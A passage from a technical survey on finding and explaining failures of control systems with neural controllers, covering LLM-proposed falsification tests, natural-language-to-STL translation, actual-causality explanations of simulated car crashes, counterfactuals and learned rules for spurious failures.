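On three of the six requirements, robustness alone succeeded in 74 to 100 per cent of runs, so the students' success there is little evidence that their scores helped. But on the condenser, which has a neural controller, both students' scores found a violation, one of them after 111 simulations, whereas the developers' scores had found none in 50 runs of up to 300 simulations. Each student's score was run only once, so this could be luck, but it suggests that results depend heavily on who writes the score.

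A good guess about what will cause a failure can greatly shorten the search. For a model of a medical ventilator, the team suspected that a sudden drop in the patient's breathing effort would cause trouble, and wrote a score that rewarded such drops. ATheNA needed eight simulations to find a test in which the pressure reached 34.3 centimetres of water, above the limit of 30. The team didn't try the other scores on this model, so we can't tell how much the guess helped.

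### LLM-Falsifier: a language model proposes the tests

Writing a score takes time and some understanding of the system. A language model has read a great deal about cars and aircraft, so it might supply some of that understanding itself. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested this idea with LLM-Falsifier, which works as follows:

1. A program reads the names and ranges of the inputs from the model files and puts them into a prompt, together with the requirement.
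2. The language model replies with one test, such as seven throttle values and three brake values.
3. The simulator runs the test, and a monitor calculates its robustness.
4. If the robustness is negative, the search ends. Otherwise, the program adds the test and its result to the prompt and asks for another.

The prompt includes the last ten tests in the order they ran. This history is empty at first, so the language model has to propose the first test from the description alone.

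The team compared four versions of the prompt, each of which adds to the one before:

- MP1 gives numbered inputs with their ranges, and the robustness of earlier tests.
- MP2 adds the STL formula and the names of the inputs and outputs, such as "throttle" and "speed".
- MP3 adds the values of the outputs at several moments in each earlier test.
- MP4 adds the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness, and the output values at that moment.

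A monitor finds the critical time by recording which moment supplied the lowest or highest value at each step of the robustness calculation. If one time operator contains another, the inner one determines the critical time. One example uses the requirement "at every moment from 0 to 10 seconds, x must be at least 0 at some point between one and three seconds later". The worst starting moment is 2 seconds, so x has to be at least 0 at some point between 3 and 5 seconds. The highest value of x in that period occurs at 3 seconds, which is therefore the critical time. Lowering x slightly at that moment reduced the robustness from 0.60 to 0.54.

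### How much does the language model know?

LLM-Falsifier took its 14 first places out of 21, two of them tied with another tool, using the full prompt and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Tools were ranked by success rate, then by average number of simulations. On six requirements, LLM-Falsifier's first test found a violation in all ten attempts. A numerical search has no results to learn from before its first test, although FReaK also needed only one simulation on one of the six, the F-16's ground avoidance.

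The team compared the prompts using a smaller model, GPT-5 nano. The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded, with the average number of simulations in brackets.

| Requirement | MP1 | MP2 | MP3 | MP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
| Speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds if engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 | 5 (60.2) | 9 (50.7) | 10 (14.2) | 10 (9.3) |
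| Gaps between chasing cars (CC5) | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |
| Magnet's first three seconds | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |
| Magnet settles, tolerance 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the simple speed limit, the names and the formula accounted for nearly all the improvement. For the requirement that also involves engine speed, the language model benefited more from seeing the results of earlier tests. But more information doesn't always help, since the barest prompt did best on the chasing cars.

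For the magnet's first three seconds, random sampling with the flexible input format had found no violation. Surprisingly, GPT-5 nano found one on its first try, even with MP1, a prompt that contains neither the names nor the formula. Knowledge about magnets therefore can't explain the result, so at least one of the six first-try successes is not evidence of domain knowledge. The language model may tend to output regular or extreme values, which random sampling rarely produces.

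On the magnet's settling requirement, GPT-5 mini succeeded in only one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 simulations. Random sampling needs 39 simulations on average, so it should succeed in about nine of ten attempts with the same limit. Whatever helps the language model on the other magnet requirement seems to hurt it here. The model also failed on the condenser and on the settling requirement with the wider tolerance, so it did poorly on neural controllers apart from one easy success.

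Larger models with more reasoning effort generally did better. On a requirement that all five chasing cars keep their distance from each other, GPT-5 mini succeeded ten times, GPT-5 nano once and the open model gpt-oss-20b never. GPT-5 mini had a higher reasoning setting than the other two, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the setting. All three are small models from 2025, and the strongest current models may do better on the neural benchmarks too.

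### What the reasoning traces show

Users cannot access the GPT-5 models' reasoning, so the team inspected gpt-oss-20b's. For the speed limit, its reasoning included "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." For a requirement of the form "if the engine speed stays low, the car's speed stays low", the model derived that a violation needs the condition to be true and the consequence false, then searched for a way to gain speed early while keeping engine speed low.

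Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe three typical stages in the traces: negating the requirement, proposing inputs that should cause a violation, and adjusting them based on earlier results. They treat this evidence as preliminary because the traces come from a different model than the one used for the main results. An engineer could still use such a trace to see why the program tried a particular test, but not to see what went wrong inside the controller.

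### Engineers and language models compared

ATheNA and LLM-Falsifier used the same benchmarks, so we can compare the engineers' contributions with the language models'. The table shows the share of attempts that found a violation. ATheNA had up to 300 simulations per attempt and LLM-Falsifier up to 100.

| Requirement | Robustness only | Engineer's score only | Equal mix | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
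| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0% | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| First gear stays engaged | 4% | 36% | 12% | 0% |
| Fourth gear stays engaged | 4% | 62% | 50% | 0% |
| Gap between the last two chasing cars (CC4) | 0% | 0% | 6% | 50% |

To test the speed limit, the engineers wrote a score that rewarded high throttle and little braking. Simulated annealing had to reach those values through small random changes, and it succeeded in one run out of 50. The language model used the same approach but proposed full throttle and no braking directly, which an engineer could also have done. If a designer has a specific suspicion, testing it directly is therefore a better first step than turning it into a score.

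The engineers did better than the language model on the gears. Gears take only whole values, so the robustness often doesn't change with the input and gives little guidance. The engineers had studied the model's structure, while the language model received only the names, the formula and earlier results. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest adding information to the prompt about how engine speed determines the gear.

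The language model's training data may also have included the benchmarks. The transmission model dates from 2014 or 2015, and many papers discuss it and the inputs that violate its requirements. Some of LLM-Falsifier's success may therefore come from memorization, which its developers don't discuss. However, the language model could suggest full throttle without having memorized it, and LLM-Falsifier's failures on the magnet and the condenser, which are also public benchmarks, suggest that the language model isn't just reproducing published answers. Testing it on unpublished systems, or on the same systems with misleading signal names, would help show how much memorization contributes.

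### When is a language model worth its cost?

The team compared the methods by number of simulations rather than by time. On the transmission, each round with GPT-5 mini took 81.8 seconds on average, while Formica and colleagues report about 0.36 seconds for one simulation of the same model. For the requirement that speed stay below 50 while the engine is slow, LLM-Falsifier needed 4.7 simulations, or more than six minutes. Random sampling needed 251, which would take about a minute and a half. These times come from different computers, but the difference is large enough that random sampling would probably finish first.

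The result changes if simulations are slow. If each one took ten minutes, LLM-Falsifier would need less than an hour and random sampling about 42 hours. Language-model fees for the whole evaluation were around $100, more than the classical methods cost but little compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

### Translating requirements into STL

All these methods need a precise requirement, but engineers usually write requirements in ordinary language. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, trained a small open model to translate them into formulas. Suppose an aircraft must, at some point within half an hour, be above 10,000 feet and flying at 200 knots or more. The model uses simple tools to convert these values to 1,800 seconds, 3,048 metres and 102.89 metres per second, then builds the formula "eventually between 0 and 1,800 seconds, altitude > 3048 and speed ≥ 102.89". During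 training, correct intermediate steps earned full credit only if the final formula was also correct.

On DeepSTL, an older benchmark of grammar-generated English sentences, a version of the model without the tools got 81 per cent of the formulas right. The best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, got 66 per cent. The team's own benchmark, STL-Bench, has more realistic requirements with units and calculations. The table shows the share of correct formulas on STL-Bench. The last column covers about 200 requirements that people wrote in English and Chinese.

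| Model | English, automatic check | English, people judge meaning | Chinese, automatic check | Chinese, people judge meaning | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% | 47% | 51% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% | 27% | 51% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% | 27% | 49% | 53% |

The automatic check compares each formula with a reference and can reject a formula that has the same meaning but is written differently. When people judged the meaning of 100 formulas per language, ReasonSTL's large lead disappeared. ReasonSTL's main advantage is that a company can run it on its own computers without sending confidential requirements to another firm. Newer commercial models may be more accurate, but about half of the formulas in these tests were wrong.

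In English, ReasonSTL's formulas had the right structure in 56 per cent of cases and were completely right in 51 per cent. So about nine in ten of the wrong formulas had the wrong structure, not just wrong numbers, according to the automatic check.

Ambiguous wording about events causes some of these errors. Consider the requirement "when the temperature rises above 100, the valve must open within 5 seconds". It could apply only when the temperature crosses 100, or at every moment the temperature is above 100. If the valve opens within 5 seconds and then closes for a minute while the temperature stays high, the system meets the requirement only under the first interpretation. Ye and colleagues found that their model fails mainly on ambiguous events and signal naming, while the commercial models also invented operators and made conversion mistakes.

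Sometimes a sentence has several valid readings. In "Reach the dock within 10 seconds and avoid the wall for 5 seconds", the 5 seconds could begin at the start or on arrival. A boat that reaches the dock after 8 seconds and hits the wall after 10 passes under the first reading and fails under the second. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT had to list all the readings of five ambiguous sentences. It found every reading for three sentences, four of the five readings for another, and neither of the two for the last. Of the 14 formulas it produced, 11 matched a valid reading, and most of the errors came from attaching a condition to the wrong time.

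A program can list the possible readings of a requirement, but only someone who knows its purpose can choose between them. *ClarifySTL* (2026) proposes an interactive agent that clarifies the requirement while translating it into a formula. The person still has to check that the formula uses the right signals, limits and units, starts each time window at the right moment, and doesn't confuse events with lasting conditions. Otherwise, the search may produce convincing counterexamples to a requirement nobody intended, or miss violations of the intended one.

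People who don't know temporal logic find this check difficult and can misread even short formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), which concerns a related logic, considers two aids: a short explanation that links each part of the sentence to a part of the formula, and a timeline that shows when each condition applies. The same language model produces the formula and the explanation, so both may contain the same misinterpretation of the sentence.

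A designer can also test the formula on a few runs they already know how to judge, such as the one where the boat hits the wall two seconds after arriving. If the designer considers that run a failure but the formula gives it positive robustness, the formula doesn't express what the designer meant.

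## What explains a single failure?

Once the requirement expresses what the designer meant, a search may find a run that violates it. Suppose in this run a neural network steered a car along a track with many obstacles and the car hit one. The designer wants to know which of the other obstacles contributed to the collision.

The closed loop makes the root cause of a failure hard to see in the trajectory, as Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*. For example, an obstacle near the start can shift the car's path slightly and contribute to a crash much later.

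### When the "but for" test fails

Under the standard legal test, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a well-known case where this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, so the test wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause.

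Actual causality is a theory of what caused a particular event, as opposed to general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". In Halpern's version, a set of facts caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The facts and the outcome both occurred.
- The outcome would not have occurred if those facts had been different. For this comparison, we may hold some other facts as they actually were.
- No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

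What counts as the cause of the broken bottle depends on which facts the model includes. If it includes only the two throws and whether the bottle breaks, neither throw is a cause on its own, but the two together are, because the bottle survives only if nobody throws. If the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's did not. The bottle would then stay intact without Suzy's throw, so her throw alone is a cause.

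### Sufficient and necessary explanations

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to a simulated car with a neural controller. The model has one variable per obstacle, which is 1 if the obstacle is in its original place and 0 if it is gone. A program can set these variables in any combination, rerun the simulation and check whether the car fails in the same way, all without access to the network's weights.

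For a set S of obstacles, let F(S) = 1 if the car fails in the same way when only those obstacles are on the track. Elimelech and colleagues call S a sufficient explanation if F(S) = 1 and no smaller subset of S also gives 1.

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) added necessary explanations in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*. A necessary explanation is a set N whose removal from the full scene V changes the outcome, so that F(V without N) = 0, while removing only part of N does not.

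In their example, the car crashes into obstacle 6:

| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| All | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

This scene has at least two sufficient explanations, {3, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6}. Obstacles 1 and 3 are like the two rocks, because removing only one of them doesn't prevent the crash. Together they form a necessary explanation, although they can't cause this crash on their own. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent the crash, but the designer learns nothing new from that.

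The two kinds of explanation have different uses. To create more failing tests, a designer can keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6 and vary the others. The necessary explanation shows what would have prevented the crash, but it guarantees only that the car no longer fails in the same way, so the car may still hit a different obstacle.

The model also leaves out the order of events, like the bottle model that includes only the throws, so it can't show whether obstacle 1 or obstacle 3 actually pushed the car towards obstacle 6 in the original run. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that including time would make the model more accurate, but finding explanations would then take much more computation. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024) includes time by defining causes over whole executions of a system.

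### Why one kind doesn't determine the other

A designer who knows all the sufficient explanations might be able to work out the necessary ones without further simulations. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that something similar is possible for classifiers. A "why" explanation is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the classifier's answer, whatever the other inputs are. A "why not" explanation is a minimal set of inputs that could change the answer if they were different. Each "why" explanation is a minimal set that contains at least one member of every "why not" explanation, and vice versa. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) relies on the same relation.

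If the example has no other sufficient explanations, the rule gives the minimal sets that contain at least one member from each of {3, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6}. These are {5}, {6} and {1, 3}, and one of them is the published necessary explanation.

But the proof works only because fixing more inputs can never undo a guarantee. Adding obstacles can prevent a crash by changing the car's path. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a scene whose only sufficient explanation is {7, 8, 9}. Under the rule, the necessary explanations should be {7}, {8} and {9}, but removing obstacle 0 or obstacle 5 also prevents the crash, even though 7, 8 and 9 are still there. Presumably, some of the remaining obstacles steer the car away from the crash unless 0 and 5 are both present.

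The rule also fails in the other direction. Removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevents the crash, so a set with a member of every necessary explanation must contain all five, but three are enough to reproduce the crash.

If a designer removes at least one obstacle from every sufficient explanation, the remaining obstacles can't reproduce the crash, because any set of obstacles that reproduces it contains a sufficient explanation. However, this method requires a complete list of sufficient explanations, and it can miss other removals that would work, including some that remove fewer obstacles.

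The scene also shows that a "sufficient" explanation is weaker than its name suggests. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues describe it as one that causes a failure even if everything else changes, but their definition requires only that the failure occur when everything else is removed. A designer who uses one to create new tests that should fail therefore has to simulate each test to check that it does.

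### Searching through the combinations

The simplest algorithm for sufficient explanations tries every combination of obstacles and keeps the smallest one that reproduces the crash. With n obstacles, this takes 2ⁿ simulations, or 32,768 for 15 obstacles. For necessary explanations, the program removes single obstacles first, then pairs, then larger sets, and stops as soon as the outcome changes.

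A faster method first estimates how much each obstacle matters, then searches. The estimate uses the degree of responsibility, which *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) illustrates with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has responsibility 1, because changing that one vote would reverse the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes have to change before one supporter's vote becomes decisive, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6. For obstacles, responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains the obstacle. Obstacles 1 and 3 in the example each have responsibility 1/2.

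Calculating this exactly would also take too many simulations, so the algorithm estimates it:

1. Simulate a fixed number of scenes with randomly chosen obstacles missing.
2. Collect the sets of missing obstacles that changed the outcome, and discard any that contain a smaller such set.
3. Give each obstacle a responsibility of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining set that contains it, or 0 if there is none.
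4. Rank the obstacles. For a sufficient explanation, place them on an empty track in that order until the crash happens again. For a necessary one, remove them from the full scene in that order until the outcome changes.
5. Search the resulting set for a smaller one that also works.

Elimelech and colleagues tested this on 32 crashes in LiteRacer, a simple driving simulator, with eight for each number of obstacles. They used 200 random scenes to estimate responsibility, and the table shows medians.

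| Obstacles | Explanation size: exhaustive | Explanation size: guided, without step 5 | Runs: exhaustive | Runs: guided, without step 5 | Runs: guided, with step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 64 | 205 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 6 | 192 | 206 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 7 | 1,024 | 207 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 7.5 | 1,152 | 207 | 399 |

With step 5, the guided search found explanations as small as those from the exhaustive search, so two or three obstacles were enough to explain most crashes. A designer can easily examine that many together. The guided search saved simulations only in the larger scenes. With six obstacles, trying all 64 combinations took far fewer simulations.

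The exhaustive search needed far fewer than 32,768 runs for 15 obstacles because it considered only obstacles the car had sensed before the crash. The number of runs the guided search needs depends mainly on the quality of the ranking. If the first seven obstacles in the ranking reproduce the crash, step 5 has 2⁷ = 128 combinations to check, which gives 200 + 7 + 128 = 335 runs, the median for 12 obstacles. With only 100 random scenes, the ranking for 15 obstacles was so poor that the guided search took 1,261 runs, more than the exhaustive search.

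Software engineers have long used a method called delta debugging, which takes less computation. It repeatedly removes parts of a failing test as long as the test still fails. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes a compromise in which the method ensures that no single remaining part can be removed, but doesn't check whether several could be removed together. Even a simple version that removes one obstacle at a time needs at most 120 runs for 15 obstacles. None of the three papers on actual causality compares its search with delta debugging, although it would be a natural baseline.

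For necessary explanations, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues used LiteRacer and MetaDrive, a more detailed simulator. They tested 15 track configurations with 100 crashes each and 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. The program could not remove the obstacle that the car had hit, because that would have been a trivial answer. With 19 obstacles, the search guided by estimates of responsibility needed an average of about 750 runs on LiteRacer, compared with 1,120 for the exhaustive search. On MetaDrive, the averages were about 620 and 700, so the estimates were barely worth computing there.

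### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

Removing an obstacle is a large change, and the resulting rankings are coarse. In the scene with the sufficient explanation {7, 8, 9}, obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 all have a responsibility of 1, so the ranking doesn't distinguish the three that matter for reproducing the crash from the other two.

Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues therefore let the program move obstacles and defined an obstacle's responsibility as 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change that involves the obstacle and alters the outcome. With 200 random variations, obstacle 8 scored 0.90, which means a change of about 0.11 was enough. Obstacles 9 and 7 scored 0.66 and 0.55, while obstacles 5 and 0 scored 0.38 and 0.36. The three obstacles in the explanation rank highest in the new ranking.

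Both rankings were tested on 15 track configurations with 10 to 14 obstacles, measuring how early each ranking covered complete sufficient explanations. The distance-based ranking did better in 74 of 75 combinations and tied in the other. It also needed fewer simulations to find an explanation.

This approach partly resembles sensitivity analysis, which examines how the outcome responds when an input changes. Elimelech and colleagues discuss an earlier method that shifts the obstacles in a failing scene to find which parts of the surroundings are most strongly associated with the failure. This can show the designer where small changes matter, but it doesn't produce a set of obstacles that reproduces or prevents the crash. It can also miss combinations if it changes one obstacle at a time. In the first example, removing obstacle 1 or obstacle 3 alone has no effect, so both would look irrelevant.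 The inverse-sensitivity networks described earlier don't show which obstacles mattered either.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a passing test that resembles the failing one. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) describes DeCaF, a tool that produces counterfactuals for input signals such as throttle and brake. DeCaF learns from earlier tests to predict whether an input passes, uses the predictions to look for a passing input near the failing one, and checks that input by simulation. It then summarises the counterfactuals for a failing test as conditions an engineer can read.

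In one DeCaF example, the car's engine speed exceeded 4,750 revolutions per minute within 10 seconds. The counterfactual changed the throttle at the start and again around 36 seconds, and the brake from about 17 seconds. The two later changes can't have prevented a failure in the first 10 seconds, so an engineer could drop both unless the requirement also covers later times.

Tests of DeCaF on three car models, none with a neural controller, suggest that its counterfactuals often include unnecessary changes. The best version produced a valid counterfactual for 82 per cent of failing tests on average. But its necessity score, which measures how often the failure returns when the program undoes a change, averaged only 0.55 and was 0.13 on the chasing-cars model. On the other two models, this version changed every control point of the input. A designer who receives such a counterfactual knows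 that a nearby test passes, but not which changes were needed to prevent the failure.

Necessary explanations can narrow the search. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues spent a third of their simulations on finding necessary explanations and the rest on randomly moving the obstacles in those explanations. They compared this method with DeCaF and with random changes to the whole scene. The success rates in the table are averages over 300 MetaDrive crashes with 100 simulations each. The other rows are for scenes with 19 obstacles and 400 simulations.

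| | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the original crash, MetaDrive | 80% | 47% | 57% |
| Distance from the original scene, LiteRacer | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Distance from the original scene, MetaDrive | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Minutes per scene, range over track configurations | 7–19 | 8–25 | 7–19 |

On LiteRacer, necessary explanations and random search succeeded every time, while DeCaF sometimes failed. With fewer simulations, necessary explanations and DeCaF produced counterfactuals at similar distances. The distance comparison includes only scenes where all three methods succeeded.

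These results are good evidence that it helps to identify which obstacles matter before moving any. They are less conclusive about DeCaF, which was designed for signals rather than obstacle positions. Also, the success rate measures how often the car avoided the original failure, which is easier than finishing the track without any crash.

### What people still decide

The program needs several decisions from people before it can explain anything, and different decisions can lead to different explanations.

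People decide what the program may remove from a scene. Elimelech and colleagues distinguish elements, such as obstacles, which can be removed, from parameters, such as the shape of the track, which every scene needs. The program keeps the parameters fixed, so the explanation "obstacles 3, 5 and 6" means those obstacles on that particular track. Elimelech and colleagues also exclude obstacles that the car never sensed, since these can't have influenced it. This requires the simulator to record what the car sensed.

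Removing something also requires a neutral value to replace it with. For an obstacle, that value is its absence, but many of the systems in earlier sections have no obvious neutral value. A pendulum has to start at some angle, and a throttle at zero is itself an input that may cause a failure. An engineer could choose a reference value, but the explanation would then depend on that choice.

The assumption that an empty scene is safe can also fail. The algorithm for necessary explanations is guaranteed to find one only if removing everything it is allowed to remove prevents the crash. This is less certain when the obstacle the car hit has to stay, because the car might still hit it on an otherwise empty track.

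The hardest decision is what counts as the same failure. If any crash counts, the program may explain a different crash from the original. Elimelech and colleagues show a run in which the car still crashes after one obstacle is removed, but in a different place. If only an identical trajectory counts, almost any change to the scene produces a different failure, so the program can't simplify the scene. Elimelech and colleagues chose a definition in between, counting two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle.

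Even that may be too broad, since a car can hit the same obstacle for different reasons. *Bug2Scenario* (2026), which creates variations of failing driving scenes, uses a stricter definition. A new failure counts as the same one only if it has a compatible symptom, such as a collision or a red-light violation, and the record of the run matches the original root cause. Evidence for that cause can come from logs, a language model or a person's inspection, so someone may have to explain the first failure before the program can recognise a second one.

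### Do these explanations help engineers?

None of the studies tested these explanations on engineers. The three papers on actual causality measure the number of simulations, the size of explanations, the quality of rankings and the distance to a passing scene. Ghazal and colleagues reviewed DeCaF's explanations themselves and judged them all meaningful, which is weak evidence because they built the tool.

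An engineer would also have to work out from the obstacles what is wrong with the controller. Moving obstacles 1 and 3 prevents one crash in a simulator, but it doesn't repair the network, and the car may meet the same arrangement on another track. The explanation reduces the scene from 15 obstacles to three, which may make it easier to see, for example, that the network turns too late after a narrow gap.

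However, research on ordinary software suggests that the benefit is not guaranteed. Shaw and colleagues cite a study of tools that rank lines of code by how likely they are to contain a fault. The tools did not always make repairs faster, because their approach often didn't match how developers debug.

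## What do many failures have in common?

An explanation of one crash covers only that crash, while a search can return hundreds of failing runs. An engineer who reads them one by one may learn little, because many can come from the same fault and others from situations that could never occur.

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (*Dynasto*, 2026) tested two neural controllers that drive a car on a simulated two-lane highway. They trained a program to drive a second car in ways that cause collisions. For each controller, they found about 200 collisions that differed in the cars' positions and speeds, but these fell into about 12 patterns.

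To find the patterns, the team turned each run into a sequence of events, such as "the other car cuts in, nothing happens, the other car brakes, collision". The distance between two runs is the minimum number of events to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, and runs a small distance apart form a group. The number 12 depends partly on human judgement, because the team tuned the grouping to match about 100 labelled scenarios in seven groups.

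### Spurious failures

In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) call a failure spurious if the test breaks an assumption about the conditions in which the system has to work. One of their examples is an autopilot that must bring an aircraft to a chosen altitude within 500 seconds. If the test keeps the nose pointing down, the aircraft can't climb, however good the autopilot is. Such a test may show that the system needs a safeguard against bad inputs, but it doesn't show how well the autopilot does its main job.

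Humeniuk and colleagues removed spurious collisions with a rule about safe distances. When the tested car follows the other car in the same lane, the required distance in metres is

d = (v_f² − v_l²)/(2 × 5) + 0.2 × v_f + 5,

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars in metres per second. The formula assumes that both cars can brake at 5 metres per second squared and that the follower reacts within 0.2 seconds. The last term is a minimum gap of 5 metres. If both cars drive at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), d is 10 metres. If the car in front drives at only 20, d is 32.5 metres.

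A collision doesn't count if the other car cut in or braked at less than the required distance. It also doesn't count if the other car accelerated behind the tested car in the same lane at any time before the collision. This condition could discard a genuine failure that happened well after a harmless acceleration.

Such a filter works only if engineers already know which assumptions matter. If they don't, they can look for conditions the failing tests share and then decide whether those conditions are realistic.

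### Turning test results into a rule

A failure model is a rule or classifier, learned from test results, that gives the conditions under which the system fails. Suppose a neural network controls a car's speed and must avoid hitting the car in front when that car brakes. Eight made-up tests vary the speed and the gap between the cars:

| Test | Speed (km/h) | Gap (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | pass |
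| 2 | 60 | 35 | pass |
| 3 | 70 | 15 | pass |
| 4 | 85 | 30 | pass |
| 5 | 90 | 12 | fail |
| 6 | 95 | 18 | fail |
| 7 | 100 | 40 | pass |
| 8 | 110 | 16 | fail |

A rule learner first looks for the single condition that best separates failures from passes. "Speed at least 90" covers all three failures and one pass, while "gap at most 18" covers all three failures and two passes, so the learner picks the speed. It then adds the gap to exclude test 7, which gives the rule

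IF speed ≥ 90 AND gap ≤ 18 THEN fail.

The rule fits all eight tests, but its limits are rough. Among the tests with short gaps, the fastest car that passed drove at 70 km/h and the slowest that failed drove at 90 km/h, so the true limit could be anywhere in between. A test at 80 km/h with a gap of 15 metres would be more useful than another at 110 km/h.

The rule can't show whether the three failures are spurious, because the table doesn't give the speed of the car in front. If both cars drive equally fast, Humeniuk and colleagues' formula requires about 10 or 11 metres, so all three count as genuine failures. If the car in front is 18 km/h slower, the formula requires more than 32 metres, and all three are spurious.

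### Which tests to learn from

Jodat and colleagues compared two ways of generating tests for such rules. Both spend half the time budget on an initial set of tests. The program generates some of these at random and creates others between existing tests that had the rarer result, so that the set isn't almost all passes or almost all failures.

One approach then concentrates new tests near the boundary between pass and fail. It trains a regression tree to predict the fitness, which is negative for a failure. It takes the two branches with predictions closest to zero, one positive and one negative, and chooses new tests within 5 per cent of the limits on those branches. If one limit is a speed of 80, the new tests use speeds between 76 and 84. A variant instead uses logistic regression to draw a straight boundary through the range of inputs.

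The other approach uses a surrogate model to avoid simulations. The program generates a random test, predicts its fitness with the surrogate and allows for the surrogate's average error. If the prediction is 8 and the average error is 2, the estimated range is 6 to 10, so the program records a pass without running the test. If the prediction is −1, the range is −3 to 1, so the program runs the test and retrains the surrogate with the result. This approach therefore also simulates mainly tests near the boundary and relies on confident predictions elsewhere.

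The program trains seven kinds of surrogate and always uses the one with the lowest current error. On the 12 requirements that were quick to simulate, this method mislabelled about 1.4 per cent of the tests on average.

The full comparison covered 16 requirements. Twelve were for small models, mostly of flight-control functions, that run in under a second. Three were for the autopilot, which takes about half a minute per run, and one was for a router's traffic controller, which takes about four and a half minutes. None of these systems contains a neural controller. The methods need only inputs and fitness values, so engineers could apply them to a neural controller, but the results don't show how well they would work there.

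On each of the slower systems, all methods had the same time budget. For the quick models, the team limited the number of runs as if each run took as long as one on the autopilot, so that the time spent training surrogates counted realistically. They repeated each method 20 times, or 10 times on the router, then learned rules from the results and checked them on new random tests. The table shows the rules' precision and recall, measured as for STARLA's decision trees.

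| How the program chose tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 72% | 88% |
| Boundary, regression tree | 64% | 85% |
| Boundary, logistic regression | 62% | 87% |
| Random | 57% | 83% |

With surrogates, the rules correctly predicted the results of 83 per cent of tests on average. This was the best accuracy of the four, but more than a quarter of the failures they predicted were actually passes. Jodat and colleagues report that accuracy was between 2 and 14 per cent higher than with the alternatives. They note that counting individual failures would have suggested a much larger advantage, which they consider unrealistic because small changes to one failing test can produce many more failures.

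The team learned the rules directly instead of extracting them from a decision tree, because a tree can repeat the same conditions in several branches. Decision trees that used the settings of an earlier tool, Alhazen, gave 40 per cent more rules and 10 per cent more predicates (single conditions such as "speed ≥ 90"). A shorter list is probably easier to read, but the team didn't test this with readers.

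### How rules expose spurious failures

To look for spurious failures, Jodat and colleagues kept only the rules whose conditions always led to failure, and dropped any that another rule covered. This left 56 rules for the autopilot and seven for the router.

According to one autopilot rule, the aircraft fails to reach its altitude if the pitch wheel stays at −28 or below and the throttle at 0.1 or below for the first 300 seconds. The team checked this rule against the handbook for the aircraft, a De Havilland Beaver. To climb, the pilot has to open the throttle and must not point the nose down, so these failures are spurious. The team confirmed in this way that 47 of the 56 rules described spurious failures. They couldn't determine whether the failures in the other nine were spurious or real faults.

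A person has to distinguish impossible tasks from serious faults because both can produce the same kind of rule. If a driving network crashed in every tunnel, the condition "in a tunnel" would always lead to failure, but those crashes would not be spurious.

A network engineer with more than 25 years of experience approved all seven rules for the router. Six had limits close to ones he already knew. The seventh, which was new to him, predicts failure when the combined traffic in the three highest-priority classes exceeds 75 per cent of their combined maximum. This led to a check of the source code, which confirmed that these classes have priority over the others.

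The program could find this limit because the team had let it use sums of classes as features. They knew that traffic from different classes adds up. They tried all 247 possible sums as well as the individual classes, and kept the two features that predicted failures best.

### Where an update changes behaviour

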